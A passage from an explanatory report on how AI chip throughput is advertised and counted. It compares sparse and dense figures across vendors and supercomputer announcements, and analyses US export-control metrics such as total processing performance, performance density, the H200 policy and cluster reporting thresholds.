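This is almost double Trainium2's dense FP8 rate, but Trainium3 looks half as fast when compared with the 5.2 PFLOP/s given for Trainium2 in the launch post. Trainium3's FP4 rate equals its FP8 rate, an exception to the rule that halving the precision doubles the peak. Its BF16 rate is barely higher than Trainium2's, at 671 TFLOP/s against 667.

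### Cerebras and Qualcomm

Cerebras makes the largest processors on the market, each cut from a whole silicon wafer. Its CS-4 system, announced in August 2026, contains three of them. Cerebras's press release gives the system's performance as "750 PFLOPs of AI compute". StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* lists 250 PFLOP/s per wafer, with a footnote explaining that these are sparse FP16 figures, so the 750 PFLOPs include operations on zeros that the hardware skips.

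Cerebras's advertised throughput includes many more skipped operations than NVIDIA's figures do. Its hardware uses unstructured sparsity, so it can skip a zero wherever it falls and gain more than a factor of two. The advertised gain depends on how many zeros the company assumes. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) report in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* that Cerebras assumed 8:1 sparsity for its previous wafer, the WSE-3. At that ratio, the advertised 125 PFLOP/s is equivalent to 15.6 PFLOP/s dense, and reaching the full rate requires a model in which seven out of eight weights are zero.

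Sources disagree about the new wafer's dense throughput. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* gives 25 PFLOP/s dense and 250 sparse. It also reports that the wafer is the existing design at double the clock speed. If so, doubling the 15.6 PFLOP/s calculated by Xie and colleagues would give 31. The CS-4's dense FP16 peak is therefore between 75 and 94 PFLOP/s, about a tenth of the headline figure.

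Xie and colleagues complain that Cerebras no longer publishes dense figures in its marketing, but the company did give one to an audience of engineers in 2023. In that talk, *Inside the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Cluster*, Cerebras co-founder Lie (2023) listed Andromeda, a cluster of 16 systems from an earlier generation, at 1 EFLOP/s sparse and 120 PFLOP/s dense, a ratio of about eight. For a larger cluster, Lie gave only a total of 4 EFLOP/s, labelled as sparse. Buyers mostly choose Cerebras machines for how fast memory delivers data to the processor, though, which matters more than peak arithmetic for generating text quickly.

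Qualcomm, which makes chips for phones, cars and laptops, argues instead for quoting dense throughput. Its *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* explains that the company's TOPS figures are usually dense, and recommends that buyers check both sparsity and precision before comparing two products. The advice is sound, but it also serves Qualcomm's interests, because its figures look small beside sparse ones.

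The table shows peaks in PFLOP/s, or thousands of TOPS for Qualcomm:

| Chip | Precision | Dense | Sparse | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | FP4 | 10.1 | 20.1 on the data sheet only | 10.1, dense |
| AMD MI355X | FP8 | 5.0 | 10.1 | 10.1, sparse |
| Google Ironwood | FP8 | 4.6 | not listed | 4.6, dense |
| AWS Trainium2 | FP8 | 1.3 | 2.6 or 5.2 | 1.3 and 5.2 |
| AWS Trainium3 | FP8 | 2.5 | not listed | 2.5, dense |
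| Cerebras WSE-3 | FP16 | 15.6 | 125 | 125, sparse |
| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo (in the CS-4) | FP16 | 25 to 31 | 250 | 250, sparse |
| Qualcomm Dragonwing IQ9 | not stated | 0.1 | not listed | 0.1, dense |

### When the ranking changes

Suppose a buyer is choosing between NVIDIA's GB200 and AMD's MI355X. NVIDIA's largest figure for the GB200 is 20 PFLOP/s, in sparse FP4. The largest on AMD's product page is 10.1, in dense FP4. On these numbers NVIDIA's chip is twice as fast. Dense against dense, the lead vanishes:

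| Basis | GB200 (PFLOP/s) | MI355X (PFLOP/s) | GB200 ÷ MI355X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figures | 20 | 10.1 | 2.0 |
| FP4, both dense | 10 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| FP8, both dense | 5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| BF16, both dense | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

On dense figures, AMD is nominally ahead by less than 1%, so a clear ranking becomes a tie. NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra, whose dense FP4 peak is 15 PFLOP/s, stays ahead of AMD in FP4, but its lead shrinks from 2.0 times to 1.5 times.

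Even when chipmakers count throughput the same way, each can still advertise the number format that favours its chip. AMD advertises up to twice the GB200's throughput for its MI355X in a 6-bit format, which the MI355X runs as fast as 4-bit. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator competing directly against Blackwell Ultra*, Amazon's rack-scale system of 144 Trainium3 chips and NVIDIA's of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips have nearly the same dense FP8 peak, at 362.5 and 360 PFLOP/s respectively. NVIDIA's system is three times as fast in dense FP4 and nearly twice as fast in BF16.

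The Cerebras CS-4 ranks above an NVIDIA rack of 72 GB200 chips on sparse throughput but below it on dense throughput, even when both companies count operations at the same precision. The NVIDIA rack has a 16-bit peak of 360 PFLOP/s sparse and 180 dense. The CS-4 has about twice the sparse peak, at 750, but only about half the dense peak, at 75 to 94. Labelling both sparse totals "sparse FP16" would not help a buyer compare them, because NVIDIA's total is for weights that are half zeros and Cerebras's is for weights that are roughly nine-tenths zeros.

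The ranking of Trainium2 and the H100 also depends on whether sparse or dense figures are compared. At 5.2 PFLOP/s of sparse FP8, Amazon's Trainium2 appears about 30% faster than the H100, which is rated at 3.96. In dense FP8, the H100 is about 50% faster, at 1.98 PFLOP/s against 1.3.

### Isambard-AI's 21 exaflops

Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, is the UK's most powerful supercomputer. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* puts it at over 21 exaflops of "AI performance" from 5,448 GH200 chips. Each GH200 joins an ordinary processor to a GPU of the same generation as the H100, with the same tensor-core peaks. Dividing the total by the number of chips reveals the convention:

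21 × 10^18 ÷ 5,448 ≈ 3,850 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip

The only peak near this is the sparse FP8 rate of 3,958 TFLOP/s, and multiplying that by 5,448 gives 21.6 exaflops. The dense totals are 10.8 exaflops in FP8 and 5.4 in BF16. A developer training a model in BF16 has about a quarter of the announced throughput, before utilisation losses.

Slides by Alam (2024) use both conventions for the machine's second phase, which has 5,280 chips. They list it at "21 8-bit AI Exaflops", which matches the sparse FP8 peak, and also at 10.4 million AI TOPS. The second figure equals 10.4 exaflops, about half the first, and matches the dense FP8 peak.

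Supercomputers are usually ranked by Linpack, a benchmark that measures how fast a machine solves a huge system of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI* reports that Isambard-AI achieved 216 PFLOP/s, which placed it 11th in the world. Its AI figure is 97 times as large. Sparsity accounts for a factor of two, and the use of 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic accounts for another factor of two. The remaining factor of about 24 is the difference between a theoretical 16-bit peak and a measured 64-bit result.

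NVIDIA listed the 21 exaflops and the 11th place together in its announcement, without explaining that the ranking is based on Linpack scores. This could mislead readers about how Isambard-AI compares with El Capitan, the American machine that led the ranking with a Linpack score of 1.742 exaflops. Isambard-AI's 21 exaflops is twelve times that figure, but its Linpack score is an eighth of El Capitan's.

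When Google introduced Ironwood, it claimed that a pod of 9,216 chips, with 42.5 exaflops, had more than 24 times the computing power of El Capitan. Data Center Dynamics' *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood* pointed out that Google had compared its own 8-bit figure with a 64-bit one. The error comes from this difference in precision and from comparing a theoretical peak with a measured result, not from sparsity, since Google's total is dense.

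Measured Linpack scores are comparable between machines, but the theoretical peaks submitted with them are not, because the submitter chooses how to calculate the peak. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, gives the example of the A100. NVIDIA calculated the peak from the clock speed the chip could sustain during the benchmark, 1,305 MHz, while the computer manufacturer HPE used the base speed of 1,095 MHz. The lower clock speed gives a lower peak, which makes the same measured score look more efficient.

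### JUPITER and Oracle's zettascale clusters

JUPITER, in Jülich, Germany, uses about 24,000 of the same chips as Isambard-AI. NVIDIA has put JUPITER's AI performance at more than 90 exaflops, or roughly 3,800 TFLOP/s per chip, which is again the sparse FP8 rate. The dense FP8 total is about 47 exaflops, so published figures for the same hardware can differ by a factor of two. JUPITER's Linpack score is 1 exaflop.

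Oracle, which rents out computing capacity, gives its clusters' peak performance in zettaflops (10^21 operations per second). In 2024 it announced a cluster of up to 131,072 Blackwell chips with a peak of 2.4 zettaflops. That is 18.3 PFLOP/s per chip, close to the sparse FP4 peak of the B200, a slightly slower version of the chip in the GB200. In 2025 it announced Zettascale10, with up to 800,000 NVIDIA chips and a peak of 16 zettaflops. That is 20 PFLOP/s per chip, the sparse FP4 peak of both the GB200's chip and Blackwell Ultra. The dense FP4 total would be 8 zettaflops with the GB200's chip and 12 with Blackwell Ultra.

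The table restates all these totals in dense BF16:

| System | Chips | Announced (EFLOP/s) | Convention | Dense BF16 (EFLOP/s) | Linpack (EFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 21 | sparse FP8 | 5.4 | 0.216 |
| JUPITER | about 24,000 | over 90 | sparse FP8 | 24 | 1.0 |
| Ironwood pod | 9,216 | 42.5 | dense FP8 | 21 | none |
| Oracle, 2024 | up to 131,072 | 2,400 | sparse FP4 | about 300 | none |
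| Oracle, 2025 | up to 800,000 | 16,000 | sparse FP4 | about 2,000 | none |

One announced exaflop equals half an exaflop in dense BF16 for Google's Ironwood pod, a quarter for Bristol's Isambard-AI and the Jülich system, and an eighth for Oracle's Zettascale10. By the announced figures, Zettascale10 has about 760 times the throughput of Isambard-AI, but in dense BF16 the ratio is about 370. The same conversion raises the Ironwood pod's throughput from twice that of Isambard-AI to four times.

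### Counting in H100s

One way around the problem is to count in chips. Epoch AI expresses the size of AI clusters in H100 equivalents: it divides a chip's peak throughput by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Isambard-AI comes to 5,448 H100 equivalents, whatever its owners advertise. The conversion works only if both peaks are dense and have the same precision, and for some chips the choice of precision changes the answer:

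| Chip | H100 equivalents, dense BF16 | H100 equivalents, dense FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Trainium2 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| AWS Trainium3 | 0.68 | 1.27 |
| Google Ironwood | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| NVIDIA GB200 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| AMD MI355X | 2.54 | 2.54 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 4.04 | 8.84 |

For most of these chips the two columns agree, because their FP8 rate is twice their BF16 rate, as on the H100. Trainium3 and Rubin are the exceptions, so the number of H100s each is equivalent to depends on the precision the buyer trains in. As more such chips come into use, H100-equivalent figures will need a stated precision, as FLOP/s figures do.

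### The UK's target

The British government paid for Isambard-AI out of a £1 billion commitment to expand the country's AI computing capacity twentyfold within five years, according to TechFinitive's *Six Isambard-AI supercomputer facts you need to know*. The government has also stated the goal as 420 AI exaflops by 2030. That is twenty times Isambard-AI's 21 exaflops, so the target appears to be counted the same way, in sparse FP8. In dense BF16 it comes to about 105 exaflops, or about 106,000 H100s.

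As long as the government keeps to that convention, the growth it measures will be roughly real. But the term "AI exaflops" does not specify a precision, and the headline figures for new chips are now given in FP4. NVIDIA advertises 50 PFLOP/s for Rubin, so 8,400 of the chips would total 420 exaflops. The government could announce that as a twentyfold expansion over Isambard-AI, although dense throughput would be about 14 times as high in FP8 and only about 6 times as high in BF16.

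International comparisons are ambiguous in the same way. JUPITER has about 4.4 times as many chips as Isambard-AI, all of the same type, and 4.6 times the Linpack score. Sparse totals for both machines give about the same ratio. But comparing a dense 47 exaflops for JUPITER with the UK's sparse 21 for Isambard-AI makes the German machine look only 2.2 times as large. Comparisons with Oracle's clusters instead understate British capacity by about half, because Oracle counts in FP4 and the UK in FP8.

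## The US export-control metric for single chips

US regulations prescribe how companies that export AI chips from the United States must count a chip's performance, whereas the organisations behind JUPITER, Isambard-AI and Oracle's clusters chose which peak to announce. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, rates every chip on one scale that includes only dense arithmetic and adjusts for precision. A chip that scores too high needs a licence for export to China and many other countries. The bureau says it aims to keep China from using such chips to build AI models for advanced weapons, military modernisation and surveillance.

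### How the bureau rates a chip

The bureau calls its scale total processing performance (TPP) and defines it as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second. The factor of two counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. The TFLOP/s figures on chipmakers' data sheets already include this factor, so an exporter who starts from them does not double them again. The bit length is that of the longer input, so it is 8 when a chip multiplies 4-bit weights by 8-bit values.

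NVIDIA's A100 performs 156 trillion dense multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers:

2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992

If a chip supports several formats, the highest result counts. The A100's 19.5 TFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic gives 1,248, but its 16-bit result is 4,992, so its TPP is 4,992. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their results. Read literally, this sum could include the ordinary cores beside the tensor cores, since they can also multiply and add. The usual figures for NVIDIA's chips, including 4,992 for the A100, leave those cores out.

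The main limit is a TPP of 4,800. The bureau's examples of chips exactly at this limit are one that does 600 trillion integer operations per second at 8 bits and one that does 300 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. The A100 exceeds the limit by 4%.

The first version of the control, from October 2022, also multiplied bits by operations per second and used the same threshold of 4,800, but it covered only chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. NVIDIA responded by selling the A800 and H800 in China. These were versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links but the same tensor-core performance for AI work. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the condition on links. The A800 has the same TPP as the A100, so it then needed a licence too.

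### Performance density

A limit on TPP alone would be easy to get around with smaller chips. Cut an A100 into three equal parts, and each has a TPP of 1,664. Three of them do the work of one A100, but each is far below 4,800. The bureau therefore added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The applicable die area, in square millimetres, includes every logic die in the package made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced chips. The A100's die measures 826 mm², which gives a density of 6.0. Each of the three smaller chips would have the same density, because its TPP and area are both a third as large.

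The control list has two tiers for AI chips, 3A090.a and the less strict 3A090.b. A chip belongs to a tier if it meets the conditions in any one row:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The small chips made by dividing up an A100 would stay in the stricter tier under the second row. A designer can lower the density by spreading the same arithmetic over more silicon, but the extra silicon is expensive.

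The bureau considers density only for chips designed or marketed for data centres. Other chips, such as gaming cards, are subject only to the limit of 4,800. Gaming cards above that limit and data-centre chips in the lower tier are eligible for a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. If a company does need a licence, the 2023 rule sets a presumption of denial for China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and a presumption of approval for most other destinations.

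### Dense arithmetic and advertised rates

Two of the bureau's technical notes appear to conflict. Under Technical Note 2, the exporter assumes that a chip's rate is the highest value the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure. (The published text says "annual", apparently a misprint for "manual".) Under Technical Note 3, if a chip can process both sparse and dense matrices, its TPP is the value for dense ones. Since the H100, the highest value in NVIDIA's brochures has been for sparse matrices. Multiplying the H100's advertised sparse rate of 1,979 TFLOP/s by 16 bits gives about 31,660, twice its legal TPP.

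The two notes are compatible if the exporter sets aside the sparse figures first and then takes the highest dense one. That is almost certainly what the bureau intended, since Note 3 would otherwise have little effect on chips advertised by their sparse rate. (The numbering is that of October 2023. By 2026 the bureau was citing the definition of TPP itself as Technical Note 2.)

The notes don't explain what to do when a brochure contains only a sparse figure. The exporter has to convert it, and dividing by two is not always right:

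- For NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra, half of the 20 PFLOP/s in sparse FP4 gives a TPP of 40,000. The real dense rate is 15 PFLOP/s, so the correct TPP is 60,000.
- For Amazon's Trainium2, half of the 5.2 PFLOP/s in sparse FP8 gives 20,800. The dense rates in Amazon's documentation give about 10,700.
- For Cerebras's WSE-3 wafer, half of the 125 PFLOP/s in sparse FP16 gives 1,000,000. At the 8:1 sparsity that Cerebras assumed, the correct TPP is 250,000.

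None of these errors moves a chip across the 4,800 threshold, but similar errors could do so for a chip near a limit. An exporter also has a motive to assume a high ratio of sparse to dense throughput, because that lowers the rating. The safest method is to calculate the dense rate from the chip's arithmetic units and clock speed rather than take it from the brochure. Note 2 supports this approach, since it also requires the theoretical maximum rate.

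### Four NVIDIA chips under two counts

The table compares the legal count with a hypothetical one that uses the sparse rate and leaves the limits as they are.

| Chip | Dense rate (TFLOP/s) | Legal TPP | Sparse count | Effect of counting sparse rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 (16-bit) | 4,992 | 9,984 | none, over 4,800 either way |
| H100 | 989 (16-bit) | about 15,830 | about 31,660 | none, over 4,800 either way |
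| H20 | 148 (16-bit) | about 2,370 | about 4,740 | enters the lower tier |
| RTX 5090 D | 1,187.5 (4-bit) | 4,750 | 9,500 | crosses 4,800 |

The convention makes no difference for the A100 and H100, but it matters for the H20 and the RTX 5090 D, which NVIDIA made for the Chinese market and are just below a limit.

The H20 is a data-centre chip with the same 814 mm² die as the H100 but much less computing power. Its TPP of 2,370 is about 1% below the 2,400 in the third row of the tier table. The fourth row starts at 1,600, so its density matters as well:

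2,370 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20's performance density is below 3.2, so the chip falls outside both tiers. The density is low because much of the die contributes nothing to the chip's TPP.

Counting sparse rates would bring the H20 into the lower tier but not the stricter one. Its TPP would be 4,740 and its density 5.8, just under the stricter tier's limits of 4,800 and 5.92. The 4,800 TPP limit is exactly twice the lower tier's 2,400, so any chip below 2,400 stays below 4,800 when its rate doubles.

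The RTX 5090 D is a gaming card, a slower version of the RTX 5090. NVIDIA advertises it at 2,375 "AI TOPS", a label that means sparse 4-bit operations. Removing the sparsity and multiplying by the bit length gives:

2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750

The card is therefore about 1% under the limit. The full RTX 5090, at 3,352 AI TOPS, has a TPP of 6,704 and is well over it. An exporter who multiplied the advertised 2,375 by 4 without halving it, or who halved it but multiplied by 8 after mistaking it for an 8-bit rate, would get 9,500 and wrongly conclude that the RTX 5090 D was over the limit too.

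The RTX 5090 D also depends on the exemption for products not meant for data centres. The die of the RTX 5090 family measures about 750 mm², which gives this card a performance density of 6.3. A data-centre chip with the same numbers would fall in the stricter tier.

A 1% margin below the threshold is smaller than some differences between rated and measured peak throughput. In the owner's test of NVIDIA's GB10 desktop chip, dense 4-bit arithmetic ran about 2% faster than the specification. The same excess on an RTX 5090 D would raise its total processing performance to about 4,850, above the threshold of 4,800. A manufacturer's choice of rated clock speed can therefore determine whether a card exceeds the threshold.

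### What multiplying by bit length does

On most chips, halving the precision doubles the speed. Multiplying by bit length cancels this out, so the H100 gets the same TPP in both formats:

989 × 16 ≈ 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,830

Without this adjustment, a chipmaker could cross a limit just by adding a shorter number format. The adjustment also removes much of the inflation from comparisons between generations. The GB200's headline figure of 20 PFLOP/s is about 20 times the H100's dense BF16 rate. The GB200's TPP of 40,000 is 2.5 times the H100's, the same as the ratio of their dense BF16 rates.

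The cancellation fails on chips that favour one format, and then the highest result counts:

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GB200 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |
| AWS Trainium3 | 10,700 | 20,100 | 10,100 | 20,100 |

TPP overstates Rubin's advantage for a developer who trains in BF16, although the bureau has good reason to assume that a buyer will use whichever format gets the most performance from the chip.

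AMD's MI355X has its highest TPP, about 60,000, in a 6-bit format. The chip runs this format as fast as its 4-bit one, at about 10,100 TFLOP/s, and TPP multiplies that speed by 6 instead of 4. In the more common 16-, 8- and 4-bit formats its TPP is about 40,000, so an exporter who checked only those would underrate the chip by a third.

### The case for counting only dense arithmetic

Counting dense rates is not in itself more lenient than counting sparse ones. If every chip's sparse rate were exactly twice its dense rate, the bureau could count sparse operations, double all its limits and reach the same decisions. The choice of rate matters when the ratio of sparse to dense throughput differs between chips.

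Google's Ironwood has a dense TPP of about 36,900, which is 2.3 times the H100's, and no advertised sparse rate. If TPP counted sparse throughput, the H100's rating would double and Ironwood's would stay the same, so Ironwood would appear only 1.2 times as powerful. Blackwell Ultra and the GB200 have dense FP4 ratings of 60,000 and 40,000, but both would be rated at 80,000. A sparse count would therefore miss Blackwell Ultra's higher dense throughput, which every user of FP4 can exploit, and include a sparsity speedup that hardly any model uses.

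Sparse rates are also hard to define for chips like Cerebras's, because the same chip would get a different rating under a different assumption about the share of zeros. A dense rate can be calculated without assumptions about the customer's model.

### Chips built to skip more

The main objection to the dense count is that it could underrate a chip designed mainly for sparse work. Suppose a company builds a data-centre chip with a dense 16-bit rate of 149 TFLOP/s on a die of 800 mm². Its TPP is 2,384 and its density is 3.0, so it is outside both tiers. Suppose also that it can skip seven out of eight multiplications regardless of where the zeros fall. On a model in which seven-eighths of the weights are zero, it would run as fast as a dense chip rated at 1,192 TFLOP/s, a fifth faster than an H100.

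As with 2:4 pruning, the gain in training would be smaller. Two of the three equal matrix products in a training step would take an eighth of their usual time. The third, which computes corrections to the weights, would run at normal speed unless the chip also skipped corrections for weights that stay at zero. Training would be about 2.4 times as fast as the dense rate suggests, equivalent to 358 TFLOP/s. This is still more than the 312 TFLOP/s of the A100, which needs a licence.

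This loophole is mostly theoretical for now, because few developers prune large models. But a developer who cannot buy other chips has a stronger reason than most to make sparse models work. Amazon's Trainium2 and Cerebras's wafers already have sparse rates well over twice their dense rates, but both exceed the 4,800 threshold on dense arithmetic alone, so neither escapes control this way.

NVIDIA's Rubin raises a milder version of the problem. If its adaptive compression proves accurate enough for everyday use, many customers will get more than the 35 PFLOP/s that the legal count includes. Rubin far exceeds every chip-level limit either way, but a cut-down chip with the same feature might not.

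Note 3 also has a gap, because it covers only chips that process both sparse and dense matrices. A chip that accepted only sparse matrices would arguably come under Note 2, which uses the manufacturer's highest claim, and would therefore look more powerful. Few designers are likely to build one, since a chip that skips zeros can normally also process a matrix without zeros.

The bureau could close the loophole with a separate, higher limit on sparse throughput. It would then have to specify a pattern of zeros for the test, and chipmakers could design around the pattern.

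### The missing note in entry 3A991.p

The dense rule does not apply to 3A991.p, a lower-level entry on the control list. This entry covers otherwise unlisted chips that perform 8 trillion operations per second or more, or that exchange data with other chips at 150 GB/s or more. It still counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, but it omits the note about dense matrices and does not multiply by bit length.

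A small security-camera chip rated at 5 trillion dense operations per second and 10 trillion sparse exceeds the limit of 8 trillion only if sparse operations count. The entry's wording, "theoretical peak", does not specify which figure to use. Precision causes the same problem, because a chip that does 5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 10 trillion at 8 bits exceeds the limit only in the 8-bit format. The ambiguity matters less in practice than it does for 3A090, since the bureau controls these chips only on anti-terrorism grounds and any data-centre AI chip exceeds the limit many times over.

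### Memory bandwidth and the H200 policy

TPP measures only arithmetic performance, not memory capacity, memory bandwidth or the speed of communication between chips. These often limit a language model more than arithmetic does, especially when it generates text, because the chip must read every active weight from memory for each new token.

The H20 shows how large the difference can be. Its TPP is 15% of the H100's, but its memory delivers 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 for the H100. Suppose each chip runs a dense model of 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, for a single user. Every token requires reading 70 GB:

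H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens per second

H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second

The H20, which falls outside the controls, is about a fifth faster than the H100 when serving a single user. At that speed it performs only about 8 TFLOP/s, less than 3% of its 8-bit peak. The H100 is faster when serving many users at once, because each reading of the weights then serves all of them, and it is much faster at training. In April 2025 NVIDIA disclosed that the US government had begun to require licences for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth.

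The Bureau of Industry and Security's next policy for China limited memory bandwidth as well as TPP. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of NVIDIA's H200, an H100 with faster and larger memory, to approved Chinese customers. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. Officials now judge each application for a qualifying export to China or Macau on its merits instead of presuming denial. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

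The Bureau of Industry and Security names two chips that qualify, the H200 and AMD's MI325X:

| | TPP, dense | TPP if sparse | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 21,000 | 21,000 | 6,500 |
| NVIDIA H200 | about 15,830 | about 31,660 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | about 41,800 | 6,000 |

Both chips would exceed the ceiling if sparse throughput were counted, so the bureau must still have been counting dense throughput. The MI325X's dense figure is less than 1% below the ceiling. The GB200, at 40,000, is well above it.

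The definition of memory bandwidth covers memory both inside and outside the chip's package. If a chip reaches memory over a link to other devices, that bandwidth must count as either memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. The applicant has to declare both figures, but the policy sets a maximum only for memory bandwidth.

The policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the bureau published it. NVIDIA therefore cannot design a new chip to fit just under the ceiling, as it did with the H20 under the older limits. Applicants must also show that exports will not delay American orders. The total TPP of a product that a company ships to China and Macau may not exceed half the total it has shipped of that product to American customers. The counting convention does not affect this cap, because counting sparse operations would double both totals.

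An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment and confirm that the chips' TPP is no higher than the exporter declared. The bureau does not prescribe a test method, but the method can change the result. At the clock speed that NVIDIA's engineers measured in continuous use, an H100 could deliver at most about 731 TFLOP/s, equivalent to a TPP of 11,700. A laboratory that measured only sustained speed could therefore approve a declared TPP a quarter below the chip's theoretical peak. To verify the peak, it would also have to check the number of active cores and the maximum clock speed.

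Another rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to a law firm's alert, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. It also gives chip factories fewer ways to rebut an existing presumption. When a factory makes certain advanced chips for a designer that the bureau has not approved, the bureau presumes that the chips belong in 3A090.a and are meant for data centres, whatever TPP the designer claims. None of the main changes that Morrison Foerster lists alters the TPP formula or the H200 policy, but the rule does apply TPP to whole data centres, with a limit of 12 million on the computing power they may provide to Chinese companies without a licence.

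## US thresholds for whole clusters and data centres

Limits on single chips do not restrict how many chips a company connects, and training a large model takes thousands of them. The US government has therefore also set thresholds for the combined throughput of many chips. A 2023 presidential order measured this throughput in operations per second, and a November 2026 export rule measures it in TPP.

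### The reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. According to the department's notice in the Federal Register (2024), the reports had to cover each cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

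The order provisionally defined a large cluster as a set of machines in one data centre, connected at more than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. That is 100 exaflops in the units used in supercomputer announcements. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, the order's separate threshold for models.

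The definition did not name a precision or mention sparsity, so the number of H100s needed to reach the threshold depended on which peak the owner used:

10^20 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 H100s at dense BF16

10^20 ÷ (1,979 × 10^12) ≈ 50,500 H100s at dense FP8

10^20 ÷ (3,958 × 10^12) ≈ 25,300 H100s at sparse FP8

The owner of 30,000 H100s could truthfully rate the cluster at 30, 59 or 119 exaflops, but had to report it only if they used the 119 figure. Owners far above the threshold also had to choose a counting convention, so the totals that two companies reported to the government could have differed by a factor of four even if their clusters were identical.

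A company's lawyers could have defended counting either sparse or dense throughput. The phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests using the highest figure on the data sheet, which is the sparse one. But "for training AI" suggests excluding sparse figures, because 2:4 sparsity does little for training.

### What the 2024 proposal settled

In September 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce proposed permanent reporting rules in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The proposal kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second but added the words "without sparsity". It also included a note that one multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. Without that note, an owner could have counted each as one and claimed that it took 202,000 H100s in BF16 to reach the threshold. The proposal still did not specify a numerical precision.

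| Peak used | H100s needed | Possible under the order | Possible under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense BF16 | 101,000 | yes | yes |
| Sparse BF16 | 50,500 | yes | no |
| Dense FP8 | 50,500 | yes | yes |
| Sparse FP8 | 25,300 | yes | no |

The added words remove the factor of two due to sparsity but not the one due to precision. A cluster of 30,000 H100s would have been below the threshold, since its dense peak is at most 59 exaflops. A cluster of 60,000 would still have been below it in BF16, at 59 exaflops, but above it in FP8, at 119.

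The best reading of the proposal is probably that an owner should use the highest dense rate in any format suitable for training. That gives one answer for the H100, but the answer changes whenever developers learn to train in a shorter format. NVIDIA's engineers have already trained a model on 6,144 GB200 chips with a mix of 4-, 8- and 16-bit arithmetic. A cluster of that size has a peak of 15 exaflops in dense BF16, 61 in dense FP4 and 123 in sparse FP4. It would have stayed under the proposed threshold on any dense count, but the order's wording could be read to allow a sparse count, which would have put it over. If FP4 qualifies as a training format, 10,000 GB200s reach 10^20 operations per second, four times their throughput in BF16.

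The department also raised the minimum link speed to 300 Gbit/s and no longer required the machines to be in one data centre. The machines only had to be "transitively connected", meaning that if machine A has a fast link to B and B has one to C, all three belong to the cluster.

A company over the threshold would have had to report to the Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter, include any plans for the following six months, and answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. It would not have needed permission to build or use the cluster. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar objected for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that thresholds based on compute could miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. The first point is a fair criticism of any compute threshold, and the department said it expected to update its technical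 conditions as technology advanced. Few open-source projects own 50,000 H100s, so the second point applies more to the proposal's threshold for models than to the one for clusters.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised the proposal, which ended the president's instruction to collect the reports. The department had based the proposal on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry, and the revocation did not change that law. A later administration could therefore revive the reporting duty without new legislation, and would face the same question about precision if it reused the text.

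### Twelve million TPP for remote access

The second threshold is for foreign data centres that rent out American chips. For years, export law did not treat such rentals as exports. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which the Bureau of Industry and Security reaffirmed in 2014. As a result, a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country could rent chips from somebody else even though the bureau, under its licensing policy of January 2026, still presumed that it would deny the subsidiary those same chips.

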